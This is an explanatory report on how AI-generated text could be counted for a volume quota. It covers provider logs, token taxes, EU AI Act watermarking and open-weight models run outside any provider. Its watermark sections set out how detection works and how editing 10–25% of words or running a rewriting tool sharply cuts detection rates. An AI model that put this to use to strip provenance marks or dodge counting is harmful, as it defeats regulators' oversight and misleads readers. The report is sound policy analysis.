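# Open-weight language models and the counting of AI-generated text by provider

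## What a quota on AI-generated text would count

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, whatever the licence says about other uses. Users can generate text on their own machines without involving the company that trained the model. The best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, instead generate text on servers that the provider operates or rents. This difference matters for any limit on how much AI-generated text enters public circulation, because a limit requires counting the text, and the obvious place to count it is at the company that runs the model.

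A quota is an upper limit on the amount of AI-generated text in a period. A regulator could set one for an AI system, an account holder or a whole platform. A limit per system would require a provider account, which records how much text each provider's system has produced in the period. A provider is whoever offers an AI system under its own name. A provider account's coverage is the share of all AI-generated text in circulation that it records.

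### Why limit volume at all

Most rules about text, such as those against defamation or fraud, apply to one text at a time. The case for a quota begins with texts that would break no such rule. A competent comparison of vacuum cleaners harms nobody on its own, but a hundred thousand nearly identical ones can push everything else out of the search results.

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) shows the mechanism in a small experiment. When polished AI-written pages, like those website owners make to rank well in search engines, made up 67% of a pool of documents, over 80% of the search results were AI-written. The accuracy of the answers built on those results stayed stable, so checking the answers would not have revealed that the range of sources had shrunk.

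Elsewhere the burden falls on the people who have to review each new item. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) compares the effect on volunteer projects to a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of traffic knocks out a website. Maintainers of open-source software face floods of proposed code changes. The scientific repository arXiv has tightened its policy on review articles in computer science and now limits how fast authors may submit. The evidence of an effect on readers is weaker and consists mostly of complaints. The forum posts analysed in *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) describe feeds full of repetitive machine-made material. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) warns of a risk to AI developers too, because uncontrolled synthetic text in training data could lead to "model collapse", in which later models become more repetitive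 and less capable.

Economists treat this as pollution. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, start from costs: language models make low-quality text almost free to produce, while good text stays expensive, so producers shift towards the cheap kind. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) gives the argument a form that suits a quota. Its authors write social welfare as a function of the total volume of AI output, D:

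welfare(D) = benefit to buyers + profit of producers − Φ(D)

Φ(D) is the damage from the mass of AI content. It depends only on the total and falls on everyone, including people who buy nothing. A producer who adds one more text gets the profit but bears almost none of the extra damage, so the total ends up too high. The classic remedy, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax on each unit equal to the damage an extra unit does. In this model, the right tax rises as the market fills up and as searching gets harder.

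Nobody in this literature has measured Φ for text, and the model itself gives a reason not to limit volume. Its damage term falls sharply or vanishes where readers can identify verified human work, which suggests that reliable verification could achieve some of what a quota is meant to achieve. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* also grants that the tools used to produce spam have produced useful and even ground-breaking contributions, and a volume limit would count both alike.

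### What the proposals would charge

RightsTech's *Taxing the Slop*, an essay on low-effort AI content, or "slop", deliberately ignores quality. Any tax on bad content would need someone to decide what is bad, so the essay treats volume itself as the harm and proposes a tax that rises with the amount each producer generates. It does not specify a rate. It asks whether OpenAI should pay for everything that other companies' applications produce with ChatGPT or share the bill with them, and leaves the answer to politics. It does not mention open-weight models.

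The essay's starting point is a "slop tax" that the technologist Mike Pepi had advocated in the *Guardian*. Pepi's *The Slop Tax, a Brief Introduction* proposes an annual levy of about 1% of market capitalization, on a scale from 0.5% to 1.2%, for AI companies worth more than roughly $1 billion. The money would pay for cultural work through a public trust. Because the levy is based on market value rather than volume, a firm could double its output and owe the same amount if its share price did not change. Pepi's definition of an AI company includes software firms and media companies that publish with someone else's model, so a large publisher running an open-weight model would probably pay. A person running one at home would not, and neither would a small content farm.

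Other proposals do charge by the token, the word or word fragment that language models read and write. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers, as Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reported in May 2026. He would expressly exempt open-source models and models running on people's own devices. The tax would also be small at the scale that worries RightsTech, adding less than $15 to the cost of 75,000 texts of 400 tokens each. RightsTech supposes that a few extra dollars on a batch of that size would discourage the maker, but offers no evidence of how makers respond to price.

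Most token taxes are meant instead to replace the revenue that governments lose if AI displaces workers. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend taxing tokens only in final consumption and exempting business use, as a value-added tax does. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) adopt the same rule in *Position*. The rule makes sense for raising revenue but is poorly suited to slop, because it would exempt content farms, which are businesses that buy tokens as an input.

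Irwin and colleagues consider the problem of models without a provider. Under their scheme, cloud companies would log token use and report it to the tax authority. A firm that hosts an open model on its own hardware would escape the scheme, which they list among the problems still to solve. They suggest research into an international registry of advanced chips, which would show who can run a large model but not how much text it generates.

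The idea has reached the US Congress, where Rep. Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on 6 August 2026. The House referred it to committee. The bill would tax companies that develop a foundation model or sell access to one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026). PolicyRisk, another legislative tracker, says a company would owe 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3% of what it earns from AI services, whichever is larger, and both rates would rise with unemployment. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Casar's office, explains that for open-weight models the company that deploys the model would pay, but only if it uses the model to cut workforce costs. That condition would seem to exempt a spam operation that never employed writers,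 since it has no workforce costs to cut.

No jurisdiction appears to have adopted a quota on the volume of AI-generated text, though a local or very recent rule may exist. The nearest adopted measure in the survey *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) is Virginia's tax on the electricity that data centers use, which does not involve counting texts. The volume limits in force are private rules, such as the daily cap on new self-published books that Amazon introduced in 2023 (Authors Guild, 2023).

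### The unit

A regulator who wanted a quota would first have to choose what to count. The candidates include tokens generated, texts generated, texts published and readers reached.

Tokens are a convenient unit because providers already bill by them, but they are a poor measure of text. Irwin and colleagues point out that the number of tokens in the same sentence depends on the language and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces. A token quota would therefore allow less writing in some languages than in others. It would also count the long stretches of reasoning that many models produce before they answer, even though readers never see them. Providers can also adjust the count, since one text has several valid tokenizations and outsiders see only the result. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the critic Dave Friedman, who objects more bluntly that a token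 is an internal accounting unit that the taxpayer can influence. Counting computation instead would not solve the problem. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a company that improves its software and generates the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation, which would halve the count without reducing the amount of text.

Counting texts is closer to what readers and reviewers experience, but what counts as one text is unclear. Someone who asks for ten drafts and uses one could be said to have generated ten texts or one. A provider under a quota on texts could combine five short articles into a single long response so that they count as one text.

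The larger difficulty is that most reasons for a quota concern published text, but a provider can count only the text its servers generate, because it doesn't see what customers do with it. Much of what language models write never reaches the public because it is computer code, private conversation, or traffic between programs, as when one program uses a model to sort incoming e-mail and another acts on the result. A provider can also undercount published text, because a customer can generate one article and post it on a hundred sites.

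The volume published is also a poor measure of how much reaches an audience. According to figures quoted by RightsTech, the music service Deezer receives about 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, which make up 44% of uploads but less than 3% of streams. The opposite can happen with text in search results. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, AI-written text made up a larger share of what users would see than of the pool being searched.

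The right unit depends on the harm. Repository moderators spend time on every submission, whether or not it finds readers, so a quota meant to limit their workload should count published texts. For harm to training data, the relevant measure is the amount of published text, which can be counted tolerably well in tokens if everyone uses the same tokenizer. For crowded feeds, it is the number of readers, which only the platforms have.

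### Three ways to run a model

Who could count the generated text depends on where the model runs. A language model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and software that uses them to generate text one token at a time. A closed provider keeps the weights to itself, while the maker of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with a copy can run the model without permission.

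Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the model's weights so that it picks up, for instance, the tone of a particular newspaper. The result is a new model that its owner can rename and publish. Faivre and Cen ask whether a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model counts as a developer, and whether it should matter that the original was open-weight. Counting text by provider raises the same question, since somebody has to be responsible for each altered copy.

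When a model's developer runs it on its own servers, the developer can log every prompt and response. If people use the model through another company's application, that company can also log the prompts and responses, and a regulator who adds up both companies' records counts the same text twice.

A hosting company runs models, including open-weight ones, on its own servers for paying users. It can log as much as a closed provider can, while the maker of the open-weight model learns nothing about the text. Irwin and colleagues note that the large cloud companies already record how much computation their customers use and for what type of work, though counting tokens would be an additional duty. Some customers rent a bare server and install the model themselves. The server's owner then bills for machine time and has no reason to see any text, so for counting purposes this is equivalent to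 local inference.

Local inference means running a model on hardware the user controls, so no outside company sees the output. Any log would be on the user's machine, and the user could switch it off or delete it. Charging for the other two routes makes this one more attractive. Faivre and Cen raise a similar problem with taxing API use (an API lets other programs send requests to a model), which could push firms to develop AI in-house.

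### An invented month

An example with invented numbers makes it easier to compare ways of counting. In one month, 100 million new texts appear in public, each 400 tokens long. People wrote 60 million of them, and language models generated the other 40 million by the following routes.

| Where the model ran | Who could log the text | AI-generated public texts |
|---|---|---|
| Closed providers' services | The provider | 28 million |
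| Open-weight models at hosting companies | The hosting company | 8 million |
| Open-weight models, local inference | Only the user | 4 million |

Accounts at the closed providers alone would cover at most 28 million of the 40 million texts, or 70%. Including every hosting company could raise coverage to 90%, leaving 4 million texts that no company has a record of.

Now a quota limits the closed providers to 20 million texts a month. If none of the missing 8 million moves to another route, 32 million of the remaining 92 million public texts are AI-generated. The closed providers' published volume has fallen by more than a quarter, and the AI-generated share of public text has fallen from 40% to about 35%. This is the best case for the quota, because any displacement (production moving to uncounted systems) makes the drop in share smaller.

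Even this best case assumes that the closed providers can count public texts, but their logs include every response they generate, published or not. If one response in ten were made public, the logs would contain 280 million responses for the month. Applying the limit of 20 million to that total would forbid thirteen of every fourteen responses, most of them code and private conversation. Applying it only to the 28 million public responses would require finding out which responses users had published.

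## Counting at the provider with logs and watermarks

A provider has two ways to find out how much of its output users have published. It can log every response and search the public web for matches, or it can add a hidden statistical signal, called a watermark, to the text it generates and search for that signal. EU rules now require providers to mark text but leave logging optional, so providers have recently concentrated on watermarks.

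### What logs can total

The simplest way for a provider to count its output is to add up its billing records, which doesn't require storing any text. These records already show how many tokens each request used, which model responded and when. They should give a nearly exact monthly total for each system and each customer. But the total includes text that was never published. The provider also reports its own total, and would have a reason to underreport if it were close to its quota.

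To count how many of its responses were published, the provider would have to keep the responses themselves, or fingerprints of them, which are condensed descriptions that still match after small changes to the text. Someone would then compare public texts with the log, and each match would be a published response. Because people may publish a draft months after generating it, the provider would have to keep the log, most of which would be private writing, for at least that long.

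The EU's guidance discourages a log of this kind. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by working groups led by Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann, is a voluntary guide to the marking rules in the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it may log their output as a supplement to watermarking, but logging alone does not satisfy the Code. A signatory that keeps a log must limit it to output, give users control over what is logged and for how long, and delete the records once they have served their purpose. The measure does not require signatories to keep users' prompts.

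These limits protect privacy, but any count based on matching text to the log would predictably miss some output, because a spam operation could opt out of the log. A running total of tokens would probably be unaffected, since it contains no output.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office explained in July 2026 how analysing the use of a model can form part of monitoring its risks after release. This monitoring concerns what people do with a model and how it behaves, and it need not produce a total for the volume of text generated.

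### How a decoding-time watermark works

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A decoding-time watermark changes how the software makes the draw and leaves the model's weights alone. The easiest version to explain is the green-list watermark, which the software news site InfoQ outlines in *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation*. It works as follows:

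1. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce a number that looks random.
2. That number divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, with a new division for every token.
3. The software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before it draws.
4. A detector with the same key reconstructs each division and counts the green tokens in a text.

Suppose the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary and the detector examines T tokens, of which G are green. Text without the watermark should contain about γT green tokens by chance. The detector measures the excess in standard deviations, using the ordinary statistical test for a proportion:

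z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text without a watermark contains about 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. A detector that flags every text with 117 or more green tokens would wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts. If the watermark raises the green share to 60%, the average marked text contains 120 green tokens (z = 2.8), and the detector flags about 69% of marked texts. At 400 tokens, the detector has twice as much evidence from a watermark of the same strength. The threshold for the same false positive rate is then 224, the average marked text contains 240 green tokens, and the detection rate rises to about 95%.

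The evidence also depends on how much choice the model had. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a model that has just written "2 + 2 =". Only one continuation is right, so there is no choice for the watermark to influence. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker signal than ordinary prose.

Replacing a token can also remove the signal from the tokens that follow it, because each division of the vocabulary depends on the preceding tokens. Suppose the software in the 400-token example uses the last three tokens, and an editor replaces a quarter of all tokens at random. A token keeps its signal only if it and the three before it are unchanged, which happens about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The green share falls from 60% to about 53%, and the detection rate falls from 95% to about 14%. If the editor replaces only a tenth of the tokens,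 the detection rate is about 61%.

### SynthID-Text and textGrain

According to Anthropic, the watermark in its Claude models is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. InfoQ instead attributes the green-list method to Claude. SynthID-Text belongs to a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

In this family of watermarks, the key supplies the randomness for choosing each word, so no fixed boost favours particular words. If "grey" and "overcast" fit a sentence equally well, the model still picks each about half the time, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices follow it. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, compares them in a tournament of pairs using scores computed from the key, and outputs the winner. Google DeepMind tested the effect on quality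 by serving a watermarked model to some users of its Gemini chatbot, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference from those for the unwatermarked model.

A watermark of this family can still make a model more repetitive. If the key determines every choice of token, the same prompt can produce the same answer each time. OpenAI's method, textGrain, limits this repetition with an entropy budget. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. The developer sets the share of it that the key may use, and the rest of the choice stays random. In *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, Desmarais reports that Xiang Li, a co-author of the textGrain technical report, compares entropy to money that a developer can spend.

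The textGrain detector uses the key to compute a number Y between 0 and 1 for each token. In unmarked text, Y is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while in marked text it tends to be closer to 1. The detector adds up −log(1 − Y) over all the tokens. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, so an unmarked 200-token passage scores about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. A threshold of about 234 would keep false positives to 1% at that length.

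*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) concludes that sparing some of the randomness makes the watermark harder to find. *TextSeal2* (2026) suggests that no design can avoid this trade-off. It proves that a watermark that leaves the model's overall probabilities unchanged cannot yield more evidence per token than the entropy it removes. With a weak watermark, the paper's own method averaged 97% of the optimal signal-to-noise ratio across 5,169 next-token distributions from Qwen3.5-9B. If other models behave similarly, a better design could raise this ratio by only a few percent. A regulator who wanted much better detection would need longer texts or have to accept less varied ones.

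### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by that date (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026). Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the duty is binding. A provider that chooses another approach must demonstrate that it meets the same requirements (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater (Cybernews, *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*).

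The Code exempts "very short text" and calls for watermarks on plain text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Many product reviews, comments and social media posts are shorter than that. A count based on watermarks could miss them even if every provider complied, and a content farm could stay under the threshold by publishing in smaller pieces.

The law does not set a minimum detection rate either. Signatories have to measure their error rates on varied samples, and they may use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. A regulator would therefore depend on providers' own tests to know how many marked texts a count had missed.

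A watermark can also cover more than the law requires. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's watermark can appear in text that the model only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves so few of Claude's own words that the signal may be too weak to detect. Translations carry the full watermark because the model chooses every word. A count of marked texts would therefore include machine translations of human-written articles, and a regulator would have to decide whether those belong under the quota.

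### Where providers mark text and who can check

Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. The watermark started with models launched on or after 2 August 2026, and it also covers Claude models used through the large cloud companies. By December, the list in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* included older models such as Claude Opus 3. The watermark may be unreliable on six of them if a developer changes the token-sampling settings. Google already marks most of the text its models generate, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.

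OpenAI took a narrower approach when it announced textGrain on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The watermark applies by default only to eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding assistant Codex in the EU. For developers elsewhere, it is off by default but can be turned on for some models, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. In 2024, the company had decided against watermarking ChatGPT after almost 30% of users in its own survey said they would use the service less if it did. People don't always act as they say they will in surveys, but the result suggests that watermarks alone could cause some displacement, even without a quota. OpenAI also plans to release textGrain as open source, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code generated in the EU*.

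OpenAI's test results, as reported by Search Engine Journal, follow the same pattern as the green-list example. OpenAI set the detector to target a false positive rate of 1%. On subjects such as psychology, it caught about 80% of marked texts that were 200 tokens long and about 95% of those that were 400 tokens long. It did much worse on mathematics, where the wording is less flexible. In a separate test on 400-token English passages, the detection rate fell from about 92% to 66% after OpenAI replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% after it replaced 25%. OpenAI reports that textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, so a different watermark would probably not solve the problem.

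Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets the general public use its text detector. OpenAI admits researchers and expert organisations case by case, while Anthropic offers a private preview to some business customers and to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. The Code allows such restrictions for plain text because unreliable results could mislead people. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations* (Byrne, 2 December 2026) reported that Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

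A regulator is in a better position because signatories must give regulators free access to their detectors, with no limit on requests. Checking millions of texts would therefore at least be allowed. The regulator would have to query every provider separately, since each has its own key. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service. Even then, false positives would add up. If five detectors each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts and their errors are independent, about 4.9% of those texts will be flagged by at least one detector.

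### Watermarks that name the system

The watermarks on Claude and ChatGPT text show only whether a particular company's models probably helped to write it. The *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, a US Senate bill introduced by Senator Brian Schatz, would require providers to embed a more detailed, machine-readable disclosure in the AI-generated content that the bill covers. The disclosure would name the system, its version, and the date and time of creation, but would not have to identify the user.

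For text, this information would be very useful to someone keeping a provider account. The date would show which month's quota a text belonged to, and a hundred copies of one article would all carry the same time. But plain text has no place to attach such details, so the choice of words would have to encode them, along with the signal that the text is AI-generated.

Researchers call this a multi-bit watermark. Identifying one of a thousand systems and versions takes 10 bits, and recording the time to the nearest minute within a ten-year period takes another 23. All 33 bits must be encoded in the same limited supply of word choices that the simple watermark uses. *SimpleMark* (2026) describes one such method and measures how often the detector recovers the whole message, since a few wrong bits can turn it into a different one. The tests used passages of up to 300 tokens for stronger watermarks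 and 500 to 1,000 tokens for weaker ones. In a count by provider, an error in the bits that identify the system would attribute the text to the wrong company.

### Counting the invented month by watermark

In the invented month from the previous section, 100 million new texts of 400 tokens each appeared in public, and 28 million of them came from closed providers. Suppose that all 28 million carry a watermark, that none of the others do, and that a regulator checks every text with a single combined detector. If the detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, it correctly flags 26.6 million texts and wrongly flags 0.72 million of the other 72 million. The total, 27.3 million, is close to the true figure of 28 million.

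The false positives barely affect the total, but about 600,000 of them are texts that people wrote. That would be a serious problem if each flag led to a penalty for the author. OpenAI warned in 2024 that even a low false positive rate would produce many errors across large volumes of text.

Now suppose that the publishers run their texts through a program that swaps some of the words for synonyms. The providers generate exactly as much as before, but the count changes:

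| Editing before publication | Detection rate | Texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 27.3 million |
| 10% of words replaced | 66% | 19.2 million |
| 25% of words replaced | 17% | 5.5 million |

Replacing 10% of the words brings the count below the quota of 20 million, although output has not fallen. If OpenAI's editing test is a fair guide, replacing a quarter of the words in three out of ten texts would lower the count to about 20 million, so not every publisher would have to take part.

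A statistician can correct a count if the detection rate is known, but this rate depends on how heavily people edit, and a quota gives them a reason to edit more. InfoQ describes a free program that rewrites text to disrupt watermarks. Its page on the code-sharing site GitHub received thousands of stars, which are similar to bookmarks, in less than a day. An open-weight model could do the same job on a user's own machine, because rephrasing finished text doesn't require a model as capable as the one that wrote it.

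Logs are useful because editing does not affect them. If the number of flagged texts fell by 30% while the providers' token totals stayed the same, a regulator would have good reason to suspect editing. The comparison would not prove it, since users might have published less of what they generated.

Differences in where providers apply their watermarks can distort the count just as much. Suppose half of the 28 million texts come from a company that marks text only in the EU, and a fifth of that company's texts originate there. Then 16.8 million texts carry a watermark, and the count falls below the quota even if nobody edits the texts.

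None of these counts includes the 12 million texts from open-weight models. People who run such a model themselves control the software that samples the tokens and can leave the watermark out, so some researchers try to build it into the weights instead. At best, the watermark count finds 26.6 million of the month's 40 million AI-generated texts, or about 67%. After publishers replace 10% of the words, it finds 18.5 million, or 46%. This editing hides another 8 million texts, two-thirds as many as the 12 million missed from open-weight models.

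## Estimating how much text is made outside provider accounts

In the invented month, open-weight models produced 12 million of the 40 million AI-generated public texts, including 4 million on users' own machines. Nobody has measured the real figures. The nearest evidence comes from a marketplace that records which models its customers use and from internet scans that find machines running open-weight models, but neither source measures published text.

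### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests from developers and other users to hundreds of closed and open-weight models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed its records of more than 100 trillion tokens and found that open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Their share has probably grown a lot since then. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026, but only 23% in one week of July. The remaining 77% in the July week is an upper limit on the open-weight share, because it also includes other companies' closed models.

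According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), Chinese open-weight models alone passed 50% of the platform's tokens in early 2026. This estimate is compatible with Taboga's January figure only if these models' share rose quickly after January.

Somebody could count most of this text. OpenRouter sends each request to a company that runs the model on servers, so its open-weight traffic corresponds to the 8 million texts from hosting companies in the invented month. It has no records that correspond to the 4 million texts from local inference. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models, which they define as having fewer than 15 billion parameters, are the ones people most often run themselves. Small models' share of OpenRouter's open-weight traffic fell during the study, but their total use may have grown.

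Token totals also overstate the amount of text generated, because OpenRouter counts the tokens that users send as well as those that models produce. By late 2025, the average request contained more than 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output, so only about 6% of the tokens were output, and some of those were hidden reasoning. In July 2026, OpenRouter handled 58 trillion tokens a week. If the proportions had not changed, about 3.6 trillion of them were output, enough for 9 billion texts of 400 tokens. The number of those texts made public each week would be 9 million if users published one in a thousand and 90,000 if they published one in 100,000, and OpenRouter's records don't show which rate is closer.

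The way people use open-weight models suggests that the published fraction is small. Roleplay, which includes interactive fiction and chats with invented characters, accounted for about 52% of open-weight tokens in *State of AI*, and programming for another 15–20%. The remaining 30% or so included translation and general questions. OpenRouter derived these categories from about 0.25% of prompts and responses, and users could exclude their data from the analysis. A spam operation might well do that, and the sample would then under-represent the text that matters most for a quota.

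OpenRouter's customers are also an unusual group, since they chose a service built for switching between models. People who use ChatGPT through its own app don't appear in the data. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* cites trackers' estimates that China used about 180 trillion tokens a day in February 2026, which is about 40 times the volume on OpenRouter three months later.

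The open-weight share also depends on what is measured. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models account for 48% of tokens, but they earned only about 15% of the money spent. A regulator who estimated volume from sales would therefore understate open-weight use about threefold. Among scientific papers that used a single family of models in 2026, 44% used an open-weight one, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Download counts are also a poor guide. In *The ATOM Report* (2026), Meta's models have nearly four times as many downloads as DeepSeek's, although Meta's share of tokens on inference platforms had fallen to zero by August 2025.

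### Scans for self-hosted models

Outsiders can detect local inference only when the user's machine is reachable from the internet. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to anyone. Security researchers at SentinelLABS searched for such open machines over 293 days with Censys, a company that scans the internet, and found 175,108 in 130 countries (*Silent Brothers*). Slightly more than 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

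Many of these machines were online only briefly. More than a third appeared in a single observation, while about 23,000 accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Each observation records only that a machine answered the scan, so it doesn't show whether the machine was generating text. By one classification, 32% of the machines were on the networks of the largest cloud companies and another 32% were on telecom and residential networks.

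In May 2026, the security firm Cyera estimated that roughly 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed to the internet (NewMaxx, 2026). The two figures could differ because of different methods as well as growth.

Both figures leave out everyone who kept Ollama's default setting or uses a different program, probably the majority of local users. A survey could reach them, but no public survey from 2026 appears to ask people or firms how much text they generate locally.

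### How much one machine can write

Even a complete list of machines would barely narrow the estimate of how much text they produce. The 23,000 machines in the core would produce 690,000 texts of 400 tokens in a 30-day month if each wrote one a day, but about 3 billion if they all ran without a break at an assumed speed of 20 tokens a second.

One fast machine can also produce more text than thousands of slow ones that are mostly idle. A server that handles many requests at once might generate 1,000 tokens a second, or 86.4 million a day. That is 216,000 texts a day and about 6.5 million a month, more than the 4 million texts that all the local machines together published in the hypothetical month.

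The speed of 1,000 tokens a second is an assumption too. Taboga lists measured speeds for two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. These are speeds for online services, so they are only a rough guide to hardware that a user might own:

| Model and setting | Tokens per second | Texts per day | Texts in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, online service | 32.9 | 7,100 | 213,000 |
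| GLM-5.2, online service | 176.8 | 38,200 | 1.15 million |
| Assumed server with many simultaneous requests | 1,000 | 216,000 | 6.5 million |

The two measured speeds are for a single response, but a server normally generates many at once. An operator generating four responses at a time, each at GLM-5.2's speed, would exceed 4 million texts a month. If nine out of ten tokens were hidden reasoning, the operator would need to generate about 35 at a time, which is still a small operation by the standards of a hosting company.

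### Displacement under a quota

This capacity matters for displacement. Suppose a quota makes closed providers cut D public texts, and users make a share s of them elsewhere. The total then falls by less than the providers' cut:

fall in total = D(1 − s)

The quota in the invented month reduced the closed providers' public texts from 28 million to 20 million, so D is 8 million. The result depends on s, but the provider account is the same in every case:

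| Share made elsewhere (s) | Provider account | All AI-generated public texts | Coverage of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 32 million | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 20 million | 36 million | 56% |
| 1 | 20 million | 40 million | 50% |

A regulator who looked only at the account would see a 29% fall in every row. In the last row, the quota only moves 8 million texts out of the account, without reducing the total. Coverage drops below its original 70% even if nobody moves, because the quota removes only texts that the account would have included.

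Accounts at hosting companies would record some of the displaced text. If all 8 million texts moved to hosting companies, the total in their accounts would double from 8 million to 16 million, and a regulator would notice. If the texts moved to users' own machines, neither set of accounts would show an increase.

The formula assumes that people who move don't generate more text. But someone who has bought a machine to get around a quota pays little more than the electricity for each additional text. If all 8 million texts moved and their makers added 2 million, the total would reach 42 million, which is more than before the quota.

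### What determines how many users move

Price is unlikely to keep many publishers from moving to open-weight models. At the prices Taboga lists, the output tokens for 8 million texts would cost about $96,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about $14,000 with GLM-5.2, excluding input and reasoning tokens. Some publishers could also avoid paying for hardware. SentinelLABS warns that outsiders can use exposed Ollama machines to write spam while the owners pay for the electricity.

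Users don't choose on price alone, though. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter traffic from May to September 2025, in which closed models handled about 80% of tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million. Open-weight models cost $0.23 per million and reached about 90% of the closed models' performance. Users were evidently paying for reliability and to avoid the trouble of switching. By July 2026 many had apparently changed their minds, and a startup called Lindy had reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. These users could have stayed and paid more. A quota would be a stronger reason to move, because the provider could not sell them any text beyond the limit.

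Skill is a bigger obstacle for people who want to run a large model themselves. They need specialised chips and staff who can set up the model and keep it working, and Taboga expects only a small part of the market to have both. Hosting companies remove this obstacle for anyone willing to use them. One skilled person can also supply text to hundreds of websites, so the number of skilled people is a poor guide to how much text they could produce.

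The remaining obstacle is quality, but the gap between open-weight and closed models is fairly small. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the best models of each kind on an index that combines many tests of ability. The open-weight models had trailed by an average of 8 points since January, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, put it at six to seven months in October 2026.

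The best open-weight models are too large for most people's computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter. The machines in the SentinelLABS scan most often ran models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, usually in four-bit form. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

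A user who moves to a home computer would therefore give up perhaps a year of progress, while one who moves to a hosting company would give up about four months. Epoch AI's index doesn't measure how well a product review reads, and the loss may matter little for that kind of text because last year's best models could already write it well. The quality gap would probably deter a law firm more than a content farm, which suggests that s would be highest for the kind of text a quota is supposed to reduce.

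### The CopyCop network

The security company Recorded Future concludes in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that CopyCop, a Russian influence network that runs fake news sites, very likely writes its articles on its own servers with uncensored versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. The two versions the company considers most likely have 8 billion parameters each, small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer. CopyCop set up more than 300 of its sites in the first nine months of 2025, according to the same report.

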